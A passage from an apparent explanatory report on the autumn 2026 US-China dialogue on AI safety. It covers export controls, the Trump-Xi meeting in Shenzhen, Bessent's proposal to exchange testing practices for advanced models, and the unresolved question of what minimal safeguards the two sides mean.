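| 16 November | | US tightens limits on advanced chips and remote access to them |
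| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |
| 27 November | Reported date of the second round | |

China's commerce ministry protested against the October measures but in the same statement asked Washington to make good use of the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Xi met Trump three days after the new chip rules, so Beijing seems to prefer US restraint before talks but not to require it. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, rejects restraint altogether. He argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on export controls could change its position. Pressure did not end the talks that autumn, which fits his view, but events have not yet shown that it produces any safety commitments.

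United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the second round. When Gilad Abiri wrote about the dialogue for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, only the September meeting had certainly taken place.

Xiao's complaint that Beijing had no clear public agenda still largely holds. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These are broad aims, and he had stated both in July. Bessent has been more specific. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not carry out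 major military actions without human involvement. The Global Times account includes only Xi's general phrase about human control.

The Americans have not filled in the details either. According to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When an interviewer asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's offer on testing would be a natural place to start, but the published accounts of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen do not show him mentioning it.
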